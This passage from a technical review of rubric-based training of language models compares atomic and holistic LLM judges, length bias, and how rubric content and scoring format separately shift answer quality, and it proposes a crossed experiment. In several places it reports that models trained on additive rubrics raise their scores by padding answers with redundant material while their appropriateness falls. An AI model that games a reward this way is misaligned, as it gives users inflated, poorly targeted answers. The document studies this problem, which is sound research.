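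DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts on the criteria help explain the split. Among the science answers it preferred, at most 1% of the trained model's answers passed the redundancy criterion, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. The judge evidently detected the extra material but gave more weight to the greater completeness. When it scored the four criteria separately, completeness could not make up for redundancy, and the trained model lost 12 to 13 points.

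In science, the list of criteria showed a loss that the judgement of the whole answer did not reflect. The dialogue results were similar, in that both judges leaned towards the trained model although its appropriateness had fallen by 7.1 points, mostly on the redundancy criterion. Critics of rubrics usually expect the opposite, that a list of criteria will hide a loss which a judgement of the whole answer reveals.

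The judges also disagreed about ProRubric, the method that groups criteria and adds failure clauses. Its medical model scores about 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness, but when DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared whole answers, it preferred ProRubric's in 132 pairs and the untrained model's in 64. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 162 pairs and ProRubric's in 40. Whether ProRubric leaves any medical tilt to correct therefore depends on the judge and standard used, while the additive model loses to the untrained one under every judge and standard described here.

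### Split and whole judgements compared

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether judges are more accurate when they split an answer into parts. The judges saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to say whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. Missing content counted as partial support. One set of instructions told judges to split the candidate into claims and check each against the reference. Another told them to split the reference and check whether the candidate covered each piece. A third told them to judge the answer as a whole using a short written rubric that covered correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, so even the "holistic" judges had criteria.

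ASQA is a dataset of questions that have different correct answers depending on how the question is read. Half of Zhang's test answers for it were copies of the reference, and the rest contained only half of the answers in the reference.

| Judge | Splits the candidate | Judges the whole | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | – |
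| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

Judging the whole was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate than splitting the candidate, but 12.5 to 21.3 points less accurate than splitting the reference. A judge that checks only the content of the candidate can easily overlook omissions. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate, and 87% when it split the reference. Asking explicitly for completeness did not eliminate this difference in a smaller test. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers were common misconceptions, every judge was at least as accurate when splitting the candidate as when judging the whole.

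The ranking also changed with the definition of a correct label. Zhang relabelled 60 of the test answers by hand and accepted nine incomplete ASQA answers as fully supported. One gave only the date the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified, though the reference also covered its passage. By these labels, judges that split the candidate answer got 54 or 55 of the 60 right, holistic judges got 52 or 53, and judges that split the reference got 50 to 52. Differences this small, from a single annotator, can't establish a new ranking, but they do show that the best method under a strict standard of completeness may not be best under a looser one.

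Most rubrics resemble the split reference, because their criteria list content that a good answer should include. Zhang's results suggest that such a rubric will detect omissions well, but the instructions for splitting the reference did not cover claims that go beyond it. Much of the medical tilt lies in those extra claims. Splitting the candidate is closer to the precision score of Ryu and colleagues, which checks every sentence of an answer. Zhang also tried both kinds of splitting in one prompt, but this did not combine their advantages. On ASQA it did better than judging the whole but worse than splitting the reference alone, and it used over 70% more tokens than judging the whole.

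*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) compared model judges with people. It tested eight judge models with checklists that GPT-4o had written in six different ways. Each judge first assessed an answer ten times without a checklist, then used one only if its verdicts had varied, on the theory that a consistent judge doesn't need one. For choosing the better of two answers, this selective use significantly improved results in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist. Using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges. For scoring single answers from 1 to 5, selective use brought no significant improvement in any combination.

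The human scores in the second task are a weak standard. Three expert annotators scored each answer, and their scores correlated at only 0.353 on the easier questions and 0.519 on the harder ones. Furuhashi and colleagues also inspected a sample of checklist items that moved a judge's score away from the human score. They considered more than 85% of these items usable, and many resembled criteria that people had written. A gap between a checklist and people's overall scores can therefore mean that the checklist is wrong, that people ignored a valid criterion, or that the human scores are mostly noise.

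Judgements of whole answers may depend less on whether they are split into criteria than on whether the judge has the right answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six configurations of two commercial models graded answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed parts of the marking guide and measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that came from real differences between answers. Reliability was 0.880 with the full guide and 0.888 with only the official answer. With neither, it fell to 0.628, and the average score rose by 7.4% of full marks.

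The medical judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study had neither the training rubric nor a reference answer, and Lin's judges were least reliable under that condition. The medical judges did see two answers side by side, though, and comparing answers may be easier than scoring one alone. Sixteen of Lin's 24 questions also have a published official answer, whereas a worried patient's question may have several good answers. Because no humans graded the same answers in Lin's test, high reliability there shows that the judges were consistent, but not that examiners would agree with them.

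### Length as a fault and as a merit

In nearly all of these disputes, the trained model's answer is longer. Whether that is a fault depends on the request. Someone deciding whether to call an ambulance needs the decision first and little else. A researcher who asks for the methods used across a field may want all of them, not just the main ones.

ResearchQA contains scholarly questions of the second kind. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 51.8 on it, the additively trained model 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes ProRubric's lower score to its tendency to summarise the main approaches and sometimes omit niche ones. The redundancy criterion, by contrast, penalises unrequested material even when it is correct and relevant. When the researchers added such material to answers, the pass rate on that criterion fell by 25 to 38 points in every field.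 The largest fall was in writing, where both judges strongly preferred the trained model.

Judges also differ in how much their scores depend on length. Halving the response limit in medical training lowered the model's coverage by 2.8 points when Doubao-lite was the judge, but by 0.7 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was. In Lin's examinations, longer answers to the same question scored higher, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.7. But Lin found no reward for length itself after comparing the different writers, and describes the apparent bias as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses across them. Longer answers may score higher because they contain more of what the question requires.

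To separate length from quality, the researchers had the additive and ProRubric models answer again under the same 2,048-token limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answers in 83% of decided pairs in medicine and 79% in science. Extra length therefore can't fully explain why ProRubric does better than additive training, although answers under a shared limit can still differ in length. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it can't show how much of the original loss was due to length.

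Another way is to subtract points for length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card and HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark built on clinicians' real chats, both penalise longer answers. The table shows how many points per 1,000 extra characters would cancel each model's gain on HealthBench if every character carried the same penalty. This flat rate is a simplification for illustration, not OpenAI's formula.

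| Training | HealthBench gain (points) | Extra characters | Penalty that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, 4 billion parameters | 5.5 | 8,700 | 0.6 |
| Whole checklist, 4 billion parameters | 8.3 | 7,700 | 1.1 |
| ProRubric, 4 billion parameters | 8.4 | 6,800 | 1.2 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues' run with the strong judge | 9.6 | 1,400 | 7.0 |

With a penalty of one point per 1,000 characters, additive training would leave the first model worse than before, while ProRubric would still produce a slight gain. Mahmoud and colleagues' model would keep most of its gain, but that row is only roughly comparable because the starting model and grader were different. A penalty of two points would leave all three 4-billion-parameter models worse than before training. No rate is correct for every request, and a flat penalty treats a necessary warning the same as a repeated one.

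A penalty that starts only at a high threshold avoids some of this, but may rarely apply. The rubric-trained models in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* already lost reward in training for answers above 4,096 tokens. The additive model's average answer still grew to 11,700 characters, four times its original length, because that is probably only about 3,000 tokens and so below the threshold.

### Comparisons by human experts

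Doctors could settle some of these disagreements by reading the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues consulted medical and scientific experts, but the experts only marked whether answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo met individual criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* likewise checks its main judge against physicians' labels for single criteria. Neither study includes a blind comparison in which human experts choose between a model's answers from before and after rubric training.

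The closest human evidence comes from fiction, where professional annotators preferred the stories of Motwani and colleagues' trained model. This agrees with both AI judges' verdicts on writing, but it is little evidence about medicine, where the reported losses are largest. A medical comparison would need several physicians to judge each pair of answers. Even on the physicians' own written criteria, the average physician scores only 0.65 on the measure of agreement with colleagues, and they may disagree more about which of two long answers is better overall.

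## Testing format against content

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the medical tilt mainly to the written criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up separate verdicts. Changing only the scoring recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Several teams have run versions of the opposite test, changing the criteria while keeping the scoring fixed, but mostly without measuring the tilt.

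### Different criteria, same scoring

When Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench's own conversations with whole-checklist scoring, giving the rubric-writing model reference answers raised the score from 32.0% to 35.9%. Training with physician-written criteria gave 34.8%, no better than the best model-written criteria, even though the physicians' criteria came from HealthBench itself and so were the closest possible preparation for the test.

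In a related comparison, six models wrote criteria without reference answers. GPT-4o's criteria led to the highest score (34.2%), and those of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model led to the lowest (31.1%). A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote slightly more useful criteria than the 32-billion one.

Differences of about a point may be noise. One setup, with criteria that o3-mini wrote from reference answers, appears to have been used in all three comparisons, and it scored 35.9% in these two and 37.2% in the third. The benefit of reference answers is about three times that 1.3-point difference, but the gap between physicians and models is smaller than 1.3 points.

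The third comparison removed parts of the rubrics. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, and removing the labels for each criterion's importance raised it to 38.8%. Removing the penalty criteria left it at 37.2%. At face value, the last result counts against the idea that rubrics go wrong because they contain too little about faults.

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write weak penalties because they can't anticipate the important errors. Their instructions to the rubric writer may be another reason. Every penalty for a medical question must begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A "Does not mention" penalty punishes an omission, so it asks for more content, as a presence criterion does. The only penalty in the bicarbonate rubric, for example, takes a point from an answer that leaves out the risk of overcorrection. Removing such penalties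 does little to change the balance between rewarding what an answer includes and rewarding what it leaves out.

The wording may also have led the judge to score some answers wrongly. Under its instructions, an answer that satisfies all the criteria should get a higher rating, and an answer that leaves out the warning literally satisfies "does not mention the risks". According to a footnote, the penalties are phrased positively, which would prevent this, but the printed medical rubric uses the negative form.

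The four general criteria, which did worse than the prompt-specific ones, required an answer to be free of errors, complete, concise and useful in practice. Two of the four are aimed at faults, which makes this list far more balanced than most rubrics. HealthBench mostly rewards specific content, so a model trained on the general list would probably score lower there even if its answers were better proportioned. The general list also used additive scoring with equal weights, so it differs from the best version in format as well as content.

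All these results are HealthBench scores, which measure coverage. Additive training on medical prompts raised coverage while appropriateness fell sharply, so a change of criteria that adds four points of coverage could have made the tilt smaller or larger.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Handshake AI that has a language model draft five rubrics, selects one, adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these rubrics did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on rubrics from the strongest competing method. This comparison may not isolate content either, because Rubricon uses only positive weights, while some competing methods also use negative ones.

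Tests of judges bear more directly on the tilt towards format. In a benchmark of 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, Chen and colleagues found that replacing model-written criteria with human-written ones raised judges' accuracy by 27% on average. As critics would predict, the model-written criteria concentrated on surface features such as format and length, and neglected whether a task was feasible or safe. However, the benchmark tests judges on existing answers. In training, Gunjal and colleagues found no such advantage for human-written criteria, perhaps because the model already had reference answers that showed what mattered.

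### Values in the wording

Anyone who writes a criterion has to decide what makes an answer good, and developers disagree about this, for example about hedging. Rubricon removes criteria that an evasive or weak answer could meet. Its pruning instructions flag negative criteria, which an answer that says nothing would pass, and criteria that reward hedging.

In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), language models write yes/no criteria in several professional roles, and another step merges the lists. The linguist's instructions include checking whether hedging hides uncertainty or expresses appropriate caution, so a cautious answer can earn credit. The AI researcher's instructions include distrust of confident claims without citations. Training on rubrics of this kind would probably reward expressions of doubt more than training on rubrics pruned by Rubricon, but confirming this would require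 a training run.

There is a good practical reason for Rubricon's rule, because an empty answer would get full marks on a list made up only of absence criteria. But applying the rule to each criterion separately shifts the list towards presence criteria. An empty answer would fail a balanced list anyway, since it would meet none of the presence criteria.

The method also drops any criterion that a weaker model meets more often than a stronger one by over ten percentage points. In an invented example, the stronger model writes longer answers, and 40% of them meet "contains nothing unnecessary", compared with 60% of the weaker model's. Rubricon would delete the criterion as misleading, and the stronger model's wordiness would become part of the standard. The method also generates deliberately bad answers and writes criteria against their defects, which is a partial safeguard, but those criteria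 go through the same pruning.

People who write rubrics bring their own values. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and a benchmark for law and finance drew on 182 professionals with experience across 114 countries. These experts know their fields' standards, but a patient or client may care about other things. Experts can also misjudge which qualities matter. In one study described in the survey, researchers compared the dimensions of a business rubric with actual sales conversions and found that some predicted conversions well, while others had almost no relation to them. Rubrics written by language models tend to be consistent within a model but differ considerably between models.

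Small differences in wording can change a judge's verdicts even when two rubrics express the same values. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave judges different versions of a safety policy. When the policy became more lenient, at least 99% of the changed verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. But the judges also changed verdicts after rewrites that kept the policy's meaning. Chen and colleagues add that someone could exploit this sensitivity to bias a judge, and through it a trained model, with little effect on benchmark scores.

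Judges can also be too insensitive to what the criteria require. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, so a judge following them should have reversed every verdict. It did so for only 16.8% of answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA, two families of open models. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand only qualitatively, so bad reversals may explain some of the failures. Even with a generous allowance for these, many verdicts would still have ignored the criteria.

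Negation may be a particular problem. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites work by Bagaria and colleagues in which a classifier that read only the criterion predicted the judge's verdict well above chance. Words such as "not" were associated with negative verdicts, and many criteria that require something to be absent contain such words. If a judge fails these criteria regardless of the answer, they have no effect on training.

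Changing a rubric's content affects training only to the extent that it changes the judge's scores. When new criteria make no difference, as in Gunjal and colleagues' test of penalties, the judge may have failed to apply them.

### How format limits content

Additive scoring needs criteria that a judge can assess one at a time, which affects the criteria developers write. Tkachenko and colleagues, for example, exclude subjective or complex criteria that a simple judge can't grade reliably. Their judge is given only the answer and one criterion, not the user's question. It can check whether an answer states the dose of bicarbonate, but not whether the explanation suits the person who asked, because it has no information about whether that person is a doctor or a relative of the patient. Someone writing the criterion could include that information, but only after deciding that it matters.

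The benefit of such restrictions is consistency. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring formats on 1,000 real chat conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Three judges ranked 16 models, first with one score from 1 to 10 per answer and then with yes/no verdicts on about 13 criteria per conversation. The two judges that disagreed most under overall scores put only 7 of the 16 models in the same position, but with yes/no verdicts they agreed on 14. The average rank correlation between judges was already 0.986 with overall scores, but the yes/no format made the ranking depend less on the judge.

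Agreement rose to all 16 positions after the researchers removed 34.9% of the criteria. They dropped criteria that every model passed or failed, those whose verdicts changed when they repeated the test, and those that the two best models failed and the worst one passed. The last rule assumes that the existing ranking is right, and the same judges and models supplied the data for the filter, so the filtering partly produced the perfect agreement. Criteria about tact or proportion would probably produce unstable verdicts more often than criteria about specific facts. If so, filtering to improve the scoring also changes what the rubric measures.

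Consistent scores can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark of legal tasks on which rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the known order of quality, against 0.908 for direct comparisons between answers.

Whole-checklist scoring also has format problems, because it relies on a numerical scale. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a scale's levels while keeping each level's definition the same, then converted the scores back and compared them with the originals. The numbers themselves influenced the judges: in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement fell by more than 0.02, a threshold the researchers had set from the disagreement between two identical runs.

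Changing the format also changes the text that a judge reads. In the grouped runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge received each group of criteria with an instruction that all of them had to hold. It returned one verdict for the group, so no program combined verdicts on individual criteria. In the whole-checklist runs, the judge had to give a rating. The wording of the criteria was the same in each case, but the judge's task differed, and its errors may have differed too.

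Even changing the weights can affect the judge. In that study, the training judge's prompt includes each criterion's weight and whether the criterion describes something good or bad. When the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, they changed both the formula and, according to the printed prompt, the numbers in the judge's prompt. In the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the prompt for judging research reports depends on whether a criterion is positive or negative. The prompt for positive criteria describes an expert who decides whether a document meets each one fully, partially or not at all. The prompt for negative criteria describes a quality-control evaluator looking for a flaw. Replacing a positive criterion with a negative one therefore also changes the judge's instructions.

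These difficulties arise because a rubric is both data that people write and part of the reward function. People can edit a sentence in the rubric without touching the scoring code, but during training that sentence is combined with the judge's prompt and the scoring formula. An edit can therefore change which answers get rewarded in ways that depend on the prompt and the formula.

### A crossed experiment

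A better test would vary content and format in the same experiment. Researchers would write two rubrics for each prompt, one with mostly presence criteria and one with a balance of presence and absence criteria. They would train models on each type of rubric with additive scoring and with whole-checklist scoring, which gives four combinations. The prompts, the judge model and the length limit would stay the same. Each combination would need several training runs.

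The two rubrics should have the same number of criteria and the same total weight. The absence criteria need to describe real faults, such as recommending an unsafe dose, because a criterion like "fails to mention the risk" only restates a presence criterion. Some absence criteria should use positive wording, such as "every dose given is safe", because negation may affect the judge. Before training, researchers should check the judge against experts on both kinds of criteria. Otherwise, a judge that can't detect false claims could make balanced rubrics look useless.

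After training, physicians would compare the models' answers without using either rubric or knowing which model wrote each answer. They should also see answers from the model from before this training, because a model can do better than one trained with the additive method and still be worse than it was at the start.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* already reports scores for two of the four combinations. Both use RubricHub's medical criteria, which mostly check whether something is present. Appropriateness fell from 54.1 for the untrained model to 26.0 after additive training and 36.7 after whole-checklist training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned these scores, so physicians would have to assess the answers again, but the scores can be used to illustrate how to interpret the results.

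Let $a$ and $b$ be the scores for presence-heavy criteria under additive and whole-checklist scoring, and $c$ and $d$ the corresponding scores for balanced criteria. Then

$$\text{format effect}=\frac{(b-a)+(d-c)}{2},\qquad \text{content effect}=\frac{(c-a)+(d-b)}{2}$$

$$\text{interaction}=(d-c)-(b-a)$$

The format effect is the average gain from changing the scoring, and the content effect is the average gain from changing the criteria. The interaction is how much the benefit of whole-checklist scoring changes when the criteria are balanced. The table below uses the measured values of $a$ (26.0) and $b$ (36.7) throughout, but the scores for balanced criteria are invented.

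| Possible result | Balanced, additive (invented) | Balanced, whole checklist (invented) | Format effect | Content effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only format matters | 26.0 | 36.7 | 10.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Both matter, independently | 38.0 | 48.7 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Balanced criteria make format nearly irrelevant | 46.0 | 47.7 | 6.2 | 15.5 | −9.0 |
| Balanced criteria help mainly with whole-checklist scoring | 28.0 | 50.7 | 16.7 | 8.0 | +12.0 |

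The first result would support *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and the third would largely support Mahmoud and colleagues. The third result's average format effect of 6.2 would be misleading on its own, because changing the format adds 10.7 points with the old criteria and only 1.7 with the new ones. A developer who had already balanced the criteria would have little reason to change the scoring. The fourth result could occur if a judge weighs a serious fault above a series of small merits only when it is given the whole list. Neither remedy would then help much if a developer tested balanced criteria only with additive scoring.

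An interaction is harder to measure than a main effect. If the standard deviation of scores between training runs is $s$ and each combination has $n$ runs, the standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$ for either main effect and $2s/\sqrt{n}$ for the interaction. In the existing medical runs, the standard deviation was 2.2 points for additive scoring and 0.1 for whole-checklist scoring, with three runs each. If 2 points is a typical value of $s$, three runs per combination would give standard errors of about 1.2 points for the main effects and 2.3 for the interaction. This experiment could easily detect a format effect of ten points but could miss an interaction of four. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effects would take four times as many runs.

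### Partial results in medicine and science

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* already provides some data for a second set of criteria, from medical runs with one added general criterion on directness, scope and fit to the user.

| Medical criteria | Additive | Whole checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.0 | 36.7 |
| Original plus one general criterion | 34.2 | 44.1 |

The formulas above give a format effect of 10.3 points and a content effect of 7.8. The interaction is −0.8, with a standard error of about 1.4 based on variation between runs, so there is no sign that either change makes the other less useful. This resembles the second row of the invented results, in which both causes matter independently.

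Adding one sentence doesn't make a rubric balanced, though. Because this sentence overlaps with the appropriateness score, the measured content effect is probably larger than an ordinary improvement in criteria would produce. The sentence may also count for different amounts in the two formats, because additive scoring gives it a fixed and unusually large weight, while whole-checklist scoring lets the judge decide how much it matters.

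Ryu and colleagues' experiments can't complete the table. They changed the medical criteria in several ways, but used additive scoring for every changed list and measured win rates and ratings instead of appropriateness.

In science, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports results for a slightly different set of four combinations. The researchers either kept the criteria's original wording or rewrote it in ProRubric's style, and scored the criteria either separately or in groups. The table shows the appropriateness score from one training run of each combination. The untrained model scored 52.2.

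| Science criteria | Scored separately | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 41.0 | 43.6 |
| Rewritten | 43.1 | 51.0 |

Grouping alone gained 2.6 points and rewriting alone gained 2.1, but the two together gained 10.0. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains by 5.3 points, so just over half of the improvement came from combining the changes. This interaction may be smaller, though. ProRubric, which makes both changes, gained an average of 7.5 points over three runs, and rewriting alone averaged about 1.9 over two, which would reduce the interaction to about 3 points. Even that figure is uncertain, because grouping with the original wording was run only once.

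The rewriting also changed content. For science, the model was instructed to turn listed pitfalls into conditions that fail a whole group of criteria, which take full effect only when the criteria are grouped. Part of the interaction could therefore reflect a kind of content that additive scoring can't represent.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the grouped criteria and also scored the trained models' answers, so the scores could favour the combination of both changes. In medicine, using rubrics from a different writer changed appropriateness by less than two points, so this bias is probably small there. The researchers did not report the same check for science.
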